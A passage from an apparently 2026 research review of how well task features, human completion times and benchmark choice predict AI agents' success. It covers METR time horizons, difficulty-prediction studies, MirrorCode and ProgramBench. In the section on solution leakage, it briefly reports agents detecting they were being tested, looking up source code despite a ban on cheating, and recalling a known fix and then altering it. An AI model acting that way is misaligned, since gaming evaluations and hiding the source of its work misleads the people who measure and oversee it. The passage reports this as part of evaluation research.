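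The analysis should resample whole task families and estimate difficulty in log-odds to reduce ceiling effects. It should also be repeated on only the tasks with measured human times. If a factor predicted extra difficulty for AI only among tasks with estimated times, the people who estimated them might have misjudged how long tasks of that kind take humans.

Familiarity could be tested without relying on a rater's opinion. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that HCAST labels each task as fully private, or as having a public problem, a public solution, or a public solution that is especially easy to memorize. If agents do better on tasks with public solutions than the tasks' length would predict, exposure to the answers is a likely reason. The labels would be less useful for measuring practice on similar tasks, because a developer can train a model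 on hundreds of security challenges without including the private one in METR's suite.

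## Predicting difficulty from the code and the task description

Public coding benchmarks offer far more tasks than METR's suite, and researchers have used them to predict AI success from the code an agent has to change and the problem description. These studies predict how hard a task is for AI, not how much harder it is for AI than for people. For example, agents fail more often when the correct fix consists of many scattered edits, but scattered edits slow people down too. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) takes its measures of scatter from research on human programmers, which had found that widely spread changes are more likely to introduce bugs.

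### Adding human time to the model

Including human completion time in the same model would turn one question into the other. The model would predict a task's difficulty for AI, b, from its human time t and a feature f, such as whether the fix is scattered:

b = c + k log₂ t + w f

The constants c, k and w come from fitting the model to data. If the model leaves out human time, w measures how much harder tasks with the feature are for AI. If the model includes human time, it compares tasks that take humans equally long, so w measures only how much more difficulty the feature adds for AI than for humans.

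Suppose scattered fixes take people four times as long as compact ones, and each doubling of human time lowers an agent's log-odds of success by 0.6, as on METR's tasks. The extra time alone would then lower the log-odds for scattered fixes by 1.2. If the gap is 1.2 in a statistical model that omits human time, scatter predicts failure but explains none of the difference in difficulty between AI and people. If the gap is 2.0, then 0.8 remains once human time is included, and a scattered fix would be as hard for AI as a compact one that takes people about 2.5 times as long.

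*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, which contains the Fulcrum proposal described earlier, cites the study by Ge and colleagues as one way to test whether human time is sufficient. But neither that study's model nor Al-Haque and Johnson's includes human time.

Snodin's test in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* and METR's messiness regression both account for task length, but they use ratings of broader properties rather than measurements of code.

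SWE-bench Verified would be a convenient benchmark for adding human time as a predictor, because Ge and colleagues have already rated its tasks and annotators have estimated how long each fix takes. However, some of the shortest estimates were far too low, so some of the effect of task length could still appear as an effect of other features.

### Fixing software issues with a single agent

Al-Haque and Johnson studied CoderForge-Preview, a public dataset of recorded attempts to fix issues, mostly in Python projects. The agent was the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, with up to 100 steps per attempt. An attempt succeeded if the final code passed all of the repository's tests. The analysis covered 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, with an average of 4.8 attempts per task. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks every time, 17.7% sometimes and 32.5% never.

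The researchers described each task with 54 features:

- 13 features of the reference fix (the correct change supplied with the task), including the number of lines deleted and the number of hunks, which are separate blocks of edits
- 14 features of the repository, including its size, its folder structure and the number of file names that occur more than once
- 27 features of the prompt, including its length and grammatical patterns that can make a sentence ambiguous, such as pronouns that could refer to several things.

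A program calculates all of these, so the results don't depend on an AI model's judgment. Al-Haque and Johnson trained models on 80% of the tasks and tested them on the other 20%. The table shows results for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. AUC measures how well a model separates tasks the agent solved at least once from tasks it never solved, and R² measures how well a model predicts the success rate.

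| Features | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fix | 0.846 | 0.375 |
| Repository | 0.839 | 0.350 |
| Prompt | 0.599 | 0.025 |
| Reference fix and repository | 0.861 | 0.401 |
| Repository and prompt | 0.839 | 0.361 |
| All 54 | 0.863 | 0.41 |

These predictions are strong for features that involve no test runs. Logistic regression, which only adds up the features' effects, reached an AUC of 0.750. The trees therefore gained a lot from using thresholds and combinations of features, such as a scattered fix in a repository with many folders.

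About 59% of the variation remains unexplained. Al-Haque and Johnson attribute part of this to randomness in the agent's behavior, but that part is probably small because few tasks had mixed results. With five attempts at every task, sampling error could account for at most about 0.011 of the total variance of 0.207, or 5%. Most of the rest must come from consistent differences between tasks that the model doesn't capture.

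### The leading features

To find out which features mattered most, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features. The three largest contributors were the number of deleted lines, the number of hunks and the average distance between hunks, which together made up 29% of the total contribution. Larger values of each made failure more likely.

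The number of deleted lines changed the log-odds of success by an average of 0.41, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.5. The fourth most influential feature, the number of top-level folders in the repository, changed them by 0.15. The task with the lowest predicted chance of success, 1.3%, came from the website generator Nikola. Its fix was only moderately large, but the repository had many top-level folders.

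One plausible reason is that an agent has to find every place that needs a change, and missing one can make the tests fail, but a person faces the same problem. METR's task of adding comments to ten files suggests that spreading changes across files may sometimes hurt AI more than people, but it is only one task, and it was slow for the contractor too.

The results also come from only one agent. Al-Haque and Johnson point out that the importance of folders may reflect how this agent looks for files. An agent that searches code differently might have less trouble with a wide repository, which would change how much harder the task is for AI than for people, even though the task is the same.

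### Wording in tasks of middling difficulty

The prompt features barely improve the predictions overall, but they matter more when the other features don't clearly indicate success or failure. Al-Haque and Johnson compared three groups of test tasks, divided by the predicted chance that the agent would solve each task at least once.

| Predicted difficulty | Tasks | Share with a prompt feature among the five largest contributions | Largest prompt contribution relative to largest code contribution (median) |
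|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 893 | 26.8% | 0.205 |
| Near the average prediction | 575 | 70.3% | 0.404 |
| Hardest tenth | 886 | 6.8% | 0.108 |

No single feature explains the pattern. The number of pronouns per sentence appeared most often among the leading contributions, in 11.1% of the middle group. Long chains of conjunctions and words with several competing modifiers came next.

This doesn't necessarily mean that wording affects middling tasks more. A prediction lands near the average when the contributions of the code features are small or cancel out, so the prompt features will rank higher in such tasks even if their effect is the same everywhere. If the largest prompt contribution were 0.15 log-odds in every task, a largest code contribution of about 1.4 in the hardest tasks and 0.4 in the middle group would produce the ratios in the table. A more direct test would be to compare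 the accuracy of predictions within the middle group with and without the prompt features.

The features also measure grammar, not whether a description is misleading. A sentence with three possible referents for "it" may be clear to anyone who has read the code, and a grammatically simple request can leave out the one detail that matters. Al-Haque and Johnson's weak result for wording is therefore poor evidence about vague goals, which are the focus of most proposals about unclear tasks. They suggest having a language model judge which ambiguities would lead to different implementations.

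### Repository features as labels

The repository features reach an AUC of 0.839 although they hardly distinguish between tasks from the same repository, so the model must be learning mainly which repositories the agent does well in. It could be learning that large repositories are hard, or using the features to identify each repository and memorizing how often the agent succeeded there.

Al-Haque and Johnson's split makes the second possibility easy. They divided tasks between the training and test sets without keeping each repository's tasks together, and repositories average about 29 tasks each. Even for a test task from a repository with only five tasks, the chance that none of the other four are in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Decision trees can identify individual projects by their exact size, file count and folder depth, which are almost as distinctive as a project's name.

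A repository's past success rate could then reflect many things besides its structure. The project may have been in Qwen3-Coder's training data, or a faulty test setup may make every task in the repository impossible to pass. Neither effect would carry over to a new repository of the same size.

For all of the most important repository features, higher values made the model more likely to predict failure. Arbitrary labels would not produce such a consistent pattern, which suggests that the model learned more than labels. Part of the effect of size may therefore be real. Holding out whole repositories would show how large that part is, but Al-Haque and Johnson do not report such a test. Their tenfold cross-validation gives a similar AUC of 0.851, but it can't rule out the problem unless each fold keeps repositories together.

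The features may also identify which collection a task came from. About four fifths of the tasks come from SWE-Smith, which creates most of its tasks by inserting bugs into working code, and the rest come from SWE-Rebench, which gathers real issues and their fixes. An inserted bug will often have a smaller and more compact fix than a real one. If the agent also solves inserted bugs more often, features that separate the two collections will predict success across the combined set even if they don't predict it within either collection.

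This could raise the AUC considerably. Al-Haque and Johnson don't report results by collection, but if the agent solved a hypothetical 80% of the SWE-Smith tasks and 20% of the SWE-Rebench tasks, it would solve 68% overall, close to the actual 67.5%. Knowing only which collection each task came from would then give an AUC of about 0.72.

The reference-fix features alone explain 37.5% of the variation and the repository features alone explain 35.0%, but together they explain only 40.1%. The two groups therefore explain mostly the same variation, even though one describes a single change and the other an entire project. This may be because large projects need more scattered fixes. Both groups could also reflect the same difference between collections, acting as a hidden label for the collection each task came from. Separate results for each collection would help to tell these explanations apart.

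### Predicting difficulty for many agents

To avoid depending on a single agent, Ge and colleagues combine public results from many agents on four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the similar but harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. On GSO, an agent has to make a program at least 95% as fast as an expert's version without breaking it.

Their method has two stages. The first estimates each agent's ability θ and each task's difficulty b with the item-response model described earlier, but without the discrimination parameter:

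P = σ(θ − b)

The second stage keeps these difficulties fixed and uses ridge regression to fit a linear formula that predicts them from the tasks' features. Ridge regression penalizes large weights so that the formula doesn't fit the training tasks too closely. To predict whether an agent will solve a new task, the researchers calculate the task's difficulty from its features and put it into the equation with the agent's known ability. Fitting both stages together gave slightly worse predictions on most benchmarks.

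To link the benchmarks, the researchers split an agent's ability into two parts:

θ = θ(model) + θ(scaffold)

Few combinations of model and scaffold appear on more than one public leaderboard, but many models do. Giving each model the same ability estimate on every leaderboard puts tasks from all four benchmarks on one scale. Scaffolds also have estimated abilities, and OpenHands CodeAct 2.1 scores 1.37 higher than SWE-agent 1.0. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task with SWE-agent, the formula predicts about an 80% chance with OpenHands.

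This split loses little accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicted held-out results with an AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.941 for a model that gives every agent a separate ability. It also predicted the results of new combinations of known models and scaffolds with an AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.845 for a baseline that uses only each task's average success rate. However, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data, so the estimates of their abilities are very uncertain. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding model and scaffold abilities may stop working as companies train models together with their own scaffolds.

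### Embeddings and rubric ratings

The researchers described each task in two ways, one of which was an embedding. They gave an open-weight language model the task and its reference solution, followed by a request to rate the difficulty, and took the list of numbers that represented the text inside the model. They tried 17 language models on SWE-bench Verified, and the AUC varied only from 0.791 to 0.824.

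The other description consists of 15 ratings by AI models, the same 15 on every benchmark.

| Source | Rated properties |
|---|---|
| Problem statement | Hints at the solution; specialized knowledge; logical reasoning; how unusual the task is; difficulty of verification; precision of the error description; complexity of debugging; amount of the codebase involved; likelihood of similar known problems; risk of side effects |
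| Tests | Coverage of edge cases |
| Reference solution | Complexity of the change |
| Repository | Size of the codebase; how contained the fix is likely to be; complexity of the programming language |

Several of these resemble the explanations that Snodin tested, including easy checking and familiar methods. Ge and colleagues report only how much each source of information improves the predictions, not the weights of the individual ratings, so their results can't show which of these properties matters most.

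Even published weights would be hard to interpret. A fix that involves much of the codebase will usually also need more debugging and carry a higher risk of side effects. Ridge regression spreads weight among correlated ratings like these, so a property that matters can end up with a small weight.

### Accuracy within a benchmark

On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the 15 ratings gave an AUC of 0.841. This isn't comparable to the 0.863 that Al-Haque and Johnson obtained, because the AUC depends partly on the number of agents. A model with no information about the tasks gets 0.5 when there is only one agent, but it can do much better when there are many, since a randomly chosen success probably came from a stronger agent than a randomly chosen failure did.

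Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested two simple ways of assigning difficulty, using data from 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although this method can't tell which of two tasks in the same benchmark is harder.

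Ge and colleagues allow for this with a baseline that predicts each agent's average success rate for every task. They also calculate an upper limit, or oracle, by fitting the item-response model to all the results, including the ones it has to predict. On SWE-bench Verified the baseline is 0.718 and the oracle is 0.945. The share of the available improvement that the ratings achieve is therefore

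(0.841 − 0.718) / (0.945 − 0.718) = 54%

The ratings thus provide a bit more than half of the improvement that a single difficulty value per task could add to knowing each agent's ability. Adding the embeddings to the ratings didn't help on this benchmark, but on SWE-bench Pro it raised the gain over the baseline from 0.087 to 0.106.

### Accuracy on unseen benchmarks

A harder test is to predict results on a benchmark not used in training. Ge and colleagues trained their model on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth, using only agents whose model and scaffold both appeared in the training data.

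| Test | Baseline | 15 ratings | Oracle | Share of available improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 | 54% |
| SWE-bench Pro as an unseen benchmark | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 | 37% |
| GSO as an unseen benchmark | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 | 39% |

The ratings provide a little over a third of the available improvement on both unseen benchmarks. The estimate for SWE-bench Pro is fairly precise, with a gain over the baseline of 0.125 (95% confidence interval 0.101 to 0.147). The interval for GSO is much wider, from 0.040 to 0.166.

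It is encouraging that the ratings transfer to GSO at all, since speeding up a program is quite different from fixing a bug. The rating scales had to change with the kind of work. For example, the model treats specialized knowledge as a single property, but the highest rating for it refers to obscure programming interfaces and protocols on SWE-bench and to processor caches and memory layout on GSO.

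Embeddings transferred less well than ratings, with gains of 0.096 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.087 on GSO. Combining the two also worked less well than using the ratings alone. An embedding contains much information about a task's subject and style, some of which may predict difficulty only within the training benchmarks. A predictor that uses fifteen general ratings is less likely to learn such accidental patterns.

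Krsteski and Meyer's results suggest that difficulty is much harder to predict across a wider range of work. Their 17 benchmarks include mathematics, web navigation and computer use as well as coding. They predicted each task's difficulty relative to others in its benchmark, using features such as embeddings and how uncertain small language models were at each word of a written plan for the task. The rank correlation with actual difficulty was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.225 when it didn't. If difficulties are roughly normally distributed, the predictions put about 64% and 58% of pairs of tasks in the right order, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

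*Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results unrelated to METR's messiness score, also shows how differences between benchmarks can inflate a result. Predictions from embeddings of the instructions for 9,299 tasks had a rank correlation of 0.484 with difficulty, but a simple baseline reached 0.465. For difficulty relative to other tasks in the same benchmark, the correlation fell to 0.263, while the baseline did no better than guessing. The lower figure is better evidence that the instructions help predict the difficulty of individual tasks.

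Rough predictions can still save money. A full run on SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500 per agent. Ge and colleagues used predicted difficulties to choose which SWE-bench Pro tasks to give each agent. With fewer than 30 tasks, this method measured the agents' abilities more reliably than random selection did.

### Features that require the solution

Many of these predictions use information that exists only after someone has done the work. Al-Haque and Johnson, for example, take 13 features from the reference fix, including the three most important. Without those 13, the AUC falls only from 0.863 to 0.839, but that result relies on the repository features, which may partly act as labels.

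Ge and colleagues' ratings depend on the solution more than the list of ratings suggests. Only one of the 15 is about the solution, but Claude Opus 4.6 could see the solution and the tests when it rated the problem statement. Seeing the fix makes it much easier to judge, for example, how much debugging a bug will need.

To measure what each source contributes, the researchers started with the problem statement alone and added the others one at a time. At each step, they had Claude redo its ratings using only the information allowed at that step, then chose the 15 most useful ratings again. As a result, the final values differ slightly from the main results.

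| Benchmark | Baseline | Problem statement | Plus repository | Plus tests | Plus solution | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.714 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 | 0.914 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

Someone deciding whether to give an agent a task usually has only the problem statement and the repository. Ratings based on these alone achieve about 35% of the available improvement on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56% when the rater sees everything. On GSO, they are no better than the baseline. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, also showing the rater the solution improves the ratings by almost nothing, but the rater also saw the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard, which may already include a person's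 estimate of the difficulty.

A model can estimate some properties of a solution in advance. GPT-5.4 explored each repository and rated how contained the fix was likely to be, without seeing the fix. These ratings forecast the scatter that Al-Haque and Johnson measure afterwards. Comparing the ratings with measured scatter on the same tasks would show how much of scatter's predictive value is available before anyone starts.

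The solution is also the source most likely to reveal how long the task takes a person, since a rater who sees a 300-line fix across 12 files can tell that it was a big job. Adding the solution may therefore improve predictions partly because it gives raters a better idea of how long the task takes a person.

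## Comparing whole benchmarks and fields of work

An agent's time horizon can vary far more between benchmarks than its success rate varies between tasks in the same benchmark. In July 2025, METR estimated that the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours on science questions, mathematics contests and coding, but only about two minutes on operating a computer through its ordinary interface. If the time a task takes people predicted AI success equally well on every benchmark, an agent would have about the same horizon on all of them. The 50-fold gap suggests that something about computer use makes it much harder for AI than for people, although part of the gap may come from how METR estimated the human times.

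### METR's comparison across fields

METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading agents and offered some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. It then fitted the same logistic curve it uses for its own tasks, without running any new experiments.

METR could estimate both the horizon h and the slope β for benchmarks that reported results for individual tasks or for groups such as easy, medium and hard. Many leaderboards give only one overall score, which is not enough to estimate both, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own suite, this method usually came within 25% of the original horizons.

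If every task in a benchmark took people the same time t, and an agent had an overall score of S, the calculation would reduce to

h = t × 2^(ln(S/(1 − S))/β)

An agent that completes half the tasks has a horizon of t regardless of the slope. An agent that completes 80% of them has a horizon of 5t if the slope is 0.6, but about 25t if it is 0.3. The assumed slope therefore matters most for agents that score very high or very low. Halving the slope also halves the estimated doubling time.

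Horizons on the science, mathematics and coding benchmarks were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on the two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. With a doubling time of four months, a 50-fold gap amounts to a delay of just under two years. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled only about every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on a one-hour task. It noted that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slow growth may reflect Tesla's progress more than the difficulty of driving.

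METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at the usual slope. An agent would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks less than about a fiftieth as long as its horizon, so its horizon would be a poor guide to what it can do.

Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR had used video length as the human time, although a person can skip through an hour-long video to answer one question. Another benchmark marks the parts of each video needed for the answer, and the length of those parts made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's success. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps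 of work. The exclusion of Video-MME shows that video length is a poor measure of difficulty, but not whether the time people spend answering would be a better one.

The opposite happened on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. METR assumed that hard problems take people five times as long as easy ones. For the slope to match that of METR's own tasks, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, which METR considers unlikely. It suspects that the hard problems are also harder in ways other than length.

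### Differences in how people were timed

METR had few measured human times for these benchmarks. One of its researchers timed himself on 28 mathematics problems and estimated the times for LiveCodeBench from his own interview practice. For RLBench, a set of robot tasks, METR used the length of the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues object that the method relies on benchmark-specific rules of thumb and on strong assumptions about the tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that few benchmarks report human completion times.

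The OSWorld times are also the lengths of demonstrations, and someone giving a demonstration may already know what to do. On short tasks, METR's baseliners spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions and finding their way around. Removing the same share of time from all of METR's tasks would shrink a 50-fold gap to between 12.5-fold and 37.5-fold.

For three of the benchmarks, METR also divided the time people took by their success rate, to estimate the total time a series of people would spend until one succeeded. For the last question of a mathematics contest, where METR assumed a success rate of 10%, this multiplied the estimated time by ten. METR made no such correction for its own suite, so its software horizons may look short compared with its mathematics horizons.

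Horizons also tend to be longer on benchmarks with longer tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) found this pattern in models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, though a model's horizons on different benchmarks mostly fell within about a factor of ten of its overall horizon. The pattern could arise because the fitted curve is least reliable for tasks much longer or shorter than those in the benchmark. OSWorld's typical task takes about two minutes, so METR's two-minute horizon could partly reflect the choice of tasks.

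### Newer results on computer use

*OSWorld 2.0* can help check this because its tasks are much longer, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. The table applies the formula above to newer results, using a slope of 0.6 and treating every task as if it took the median time. The horizons are rough estimates based on the assumption that OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original benchmark, has the same two-minute median.

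| Model | Benchmark | Tasks completed | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% | 13 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0% | 16 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 44.3% | 74 minutes |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), and the figure for Opus 5 comes from a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a data company. Some higher scores on OSWorld 2.0 include credit for unfinished tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6%, which Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* identifies as a partial-credit score on a subset of the tasks.

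Opus 4.8 completed a quarter as many tasks on the new benchmark as on the old one, but the two results imply similar horizons, so task length alone could account for most of the drop. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, roughly 35 to 55 times as long as these two estimates for Opus 4.8. The gap between computer use and software that METR found in 2025 therefore remained in mid-2026, and the short tasks in OSWorld don't explain it.

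Opus 5's result suggests rapid progress since then, but a ratio between horizons is hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian found that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If their curve for software tasks also applies to computer use, agents made the easier gains first.

The perception and interaction problems mentioned earlier are one reason OSWorld 2.0 is still hard for agents. A person easily closes a pop-up that moves around the screen, but an agent working from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. Among tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for the agents. This group may contain as few as nine tasks, since all its percentages are multiples of one ninth.

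### MirrorCode

Agents do worse at computer use than their software horizons imply. They may do better than those horizons imply on MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR. The agent has to rebuild an entire command-line program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

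Epoch AI gives the agent documentation, example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The agent can try any input and compare the original's output with that of its own version. It can also score its code on the visible tests any number of times. It has no internet access and must write in an assigned programming language. Epoch AI then runs the finished code in a separate environment without the original program. The code counts as a solution only if its output is exactly right on every test, including the hidden tests that make up about a third of the total.

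One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and the developers believe that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Strictly speaking, even the best versions failed the task because they missed one of 2,001 tests, which involved a rarely used command for editing dates.

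METR has not published a horizon for Opus 4.7, but with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, the usual formula predicts a success rate of 16% on a task that takes a human two 40-hour weeks and 3% on one that takes 17 weeks. Near-complete success on such a task is therefore surprising, but it is one example that the developers chose to highlight.

Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score in June 2026, solving 56% of the tasks (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, according to a passage quoted in *Import AI* (2026). Every model still failed on the most complex programs (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*). One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI has since moved to a harder leaderboard that excludes the small programs and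 allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, so its scores can't be compared with the 56%.

The human times are the weakest part of the evidence. Epoch AI presents them as the developers' estimates, not timed attempts, and the upper estimate for gotree is 8.5 times the lower one. If the true time were two or three days, the result would fit Opus 4.6's horizon reasonably well. *WeirdML Time Horizons* has a similar problem. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours on unusual machine-learning tasks, but language models estimated its human times. On the three tasks that the benchmark's creator also estimated, his figures were 3 to 8 times lower. Correcting for that would lower the horizon to between 5 and 13 hours, close to METR's figure.

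### Precise specifications or practice

If MirrorCode's tasks are easier for AI than their length implies, one explanation is that the agent always has a precise specification, because it can run the original program whenever it is unsure what its own version should do. A developer on an ordinary project might have to ask a client who hasn't decided yet. Another explanation is that developers train models on many programming tasks that tests can score, and the training data probably also includes the source code of these open-source programs. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter suggested a third explanation, that most of the programs are collections of standard functions that an agent can write one at a time.

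*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a very similar benchmark, gave very different results. It also had agents rebuild programs from documentation and a copy they could run but not read.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Programming language | Assigned | Agent's choice |
| Limits per attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
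| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Tasks Opus 4.7 solved | 56% | 0% |

Size alone can't explain this gap. The median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree, and the smallest has 212. The limits may not explain it either, because Opus 4.7 used an average of only 93 of its 1,000 steps. It seems to have usually stopped on its own before its program was correct. Visible tests would have shown it that work remained, which supports the idea that checking matters. But ProgramBench's agents could also have written their own tests by running the original program, so having a precise specification was not enough to make them use it thoroughly.

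The two benchmarks also use different scaffolds. MirrorCode's lets an agent continue after it has filled the model's context, which alone could make attempts much longer.

Other evidence would separate specification from practice more cleanly:

| Test | If the specification matters | If practice matters |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the original program and its tests with an ordinary written request for the same software | Success falls sharply | Success falls little |
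| Give agents equally precise tasks of a kind that is rare in training | Success stays high | Success falls |
| Train one copy of a model on program rebuilding and compare it with an untrained copy | The trained copy gains little | The trained copy gains a lot |

People would have to attempt the new versions too, because a vague request also slows a person down. *ProgramGym* (2026) made the training test easier to run by introducing training environments for this type of task. The same environments will make later MirrorCode scores harder to interpret, since outsiders may not know which models were trained on them.

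### Exposure to solutions and similar tasks

A model can be familiar with a task because it has seen the solution or because it has practiced on similar tasks. Outsiders can sometimes measure the first. Besides the 11 HCAST task families with public solutions mentioned earlier, Witkin found ten with public problems but no public solutions, so models may have seen material from about 60% of the 35 families he could identify. He argues that this would improve results on some tasks and not others, making the results hard to interpret.

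To estimate how much public solutions could matter, suppose an agent always solves a third of the tasks from memory, whatever their length, and has a true horizon of one hour on the rest. Its measured horizon would be about 3.6 hours, the length at which it solves a quarter of the unfamiliar tasks and therefore half of all tasks. This much exposure would seriously distort a comparison between two-hour tasks, but it is much too small to explain a 50-fold gap between fields.

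MirrorCode's developers screened its programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization doesn't seem to explain most of the successes, although Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

In another test of memorization, Yang and colleagues made agents write in a different language from the original program. If the agents had been copying remembered code, their scores should have fallen. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models. The agents also switched to Python more often, so the choice of language may have affected the scores as much as memory did.

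Solutions can also leak during an attempt. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public software projects, where the real fix is usually online. Snorkel AI (2026) calls this an inherent problem of benchmarks built from real-world data. In its own benchmark of this type, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of detecting that it was being tested in 49% of attempts, compared with 17% for Opus 4.8. Agents that showed these signs often searched for an existing solution. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but forbade cheating, their AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of attempts by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code.

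Comparing an agent's final code with the published fix can miss cases where the agent recalled that fix. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, by the security company Endor Labs, describes an agent that appeared to recall a known fix early on and then changed it. The resemblance was visible only in the record of its edits.

Practice on similar tasks is much harder to detect, and using only new problems doesn't prevent it. METR used only LiveCodeBench problems from November 2024 to May 2025, which limits exposure to the answers, but new contest problems still resemble old ones.

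Measuring the similarity directly would require access to the training tasks, including those that AI companies write themselves or buy privately. Outsiders can only guess it from a task's type, which is how GPT-5.4 produced the familiarity rating in Snodin's test. Their reasoning also becomes circular if the main evidence that a model was trained on a type of task is that it does well on it, because training could then explain any result.

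Models also tend to have practiced most in the fields where work is easiest to check, because developers can easily train them on tasks that are easy to score. Easy checking and extensive practice will therefore often occur together when fields are compared.

### Too many differences for one comparison

The gap between a two-minute and a 100-minute horizon is 5.6 doublings. If each difference between two benchmarks contributed a fixed number of doublings, the contributions would have to satisfy

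5.6 = specification + practice + perception + timing errors + everything else

This is one equation with at least five unknowns, so any single property could account for the whole gap or for none of it. Adding benchmarks gives more equations, but a formula with eight properties can match nine benchmarks perfectly, even if the properties are chosen at random. Benchmarks from the same field also tend to share most of their properties, so they provide less information than the same number of benchmarks from different fields.

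A second benchmark is more useful if it differs from the first in one important way. METR doubts that inaccurate mouse clicks fully explain the short horizons on OSWorld, although about 75% of a sample of failed attempts involved them. Its reason is that horizons were about as short on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of a web page as text.

Another problem with comparing recent models is that the model named on a leaderboard may not be the one that did the tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards passed some test prompts to the weaker Opus 4.8, at a rate of 100% on ProgramBench. A difference between Fable 5's scores on two benchmarks could therefore partly reflect a difference between the two models.

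Comparing results within a benchmark avoids many of these differences. WeirdML's creator calculated separate horizons for GPT-5 at low and high target scores on the same 17 tasks, and found a shorter horizon for high scores. He suggests that even when two results take people equally long, a high score on one task may depend on a clever idea, while a low score on another may only require a lot of routine code. Using his own lower estimates of human times made the difference larger, so overestimated times for the high scores wouldn't explain it.

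## Tasks that depend on judgement and give slow or unclear feedback

Most of the tasks compared so far have a correct result that a program can check for. Someone planning a research project has no such result, and may wait months to learn whether they picked a good idea. A task depends on judgement if it requires choosing what to do, or recognizing good work, without a quick and reliable check. AI agents do clearly worse when people grade their work than when programs do. It is less certain how much of this gap is due to judgement, because human graders also tend to apply higher standards and to expect background knowledge that an agent may lack.

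Either the agent or the evaluator may have no way to check an answer. For example, an agent that can test a hidden function on only a few inputs can't be sure of its answer, although the evaluator can score it instantly. The table applies this distinction to five tasks.

| Task | Can the agent check its work? | Can a program score the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a program in MirrorCode | Yes, as often as it likes | Yes |
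| Speeding up the training of a small language model | Yes, but tests cost money and the results are noisy | Yes, with enough repeats |
| Fixing an issue in a large open-source project | Partly, with tests and style checks | Only in part |
| Grading philosophical arguments | No | Yes, if people have supplied grades to compare with |
| Designing a new AI evaluation | No | No |

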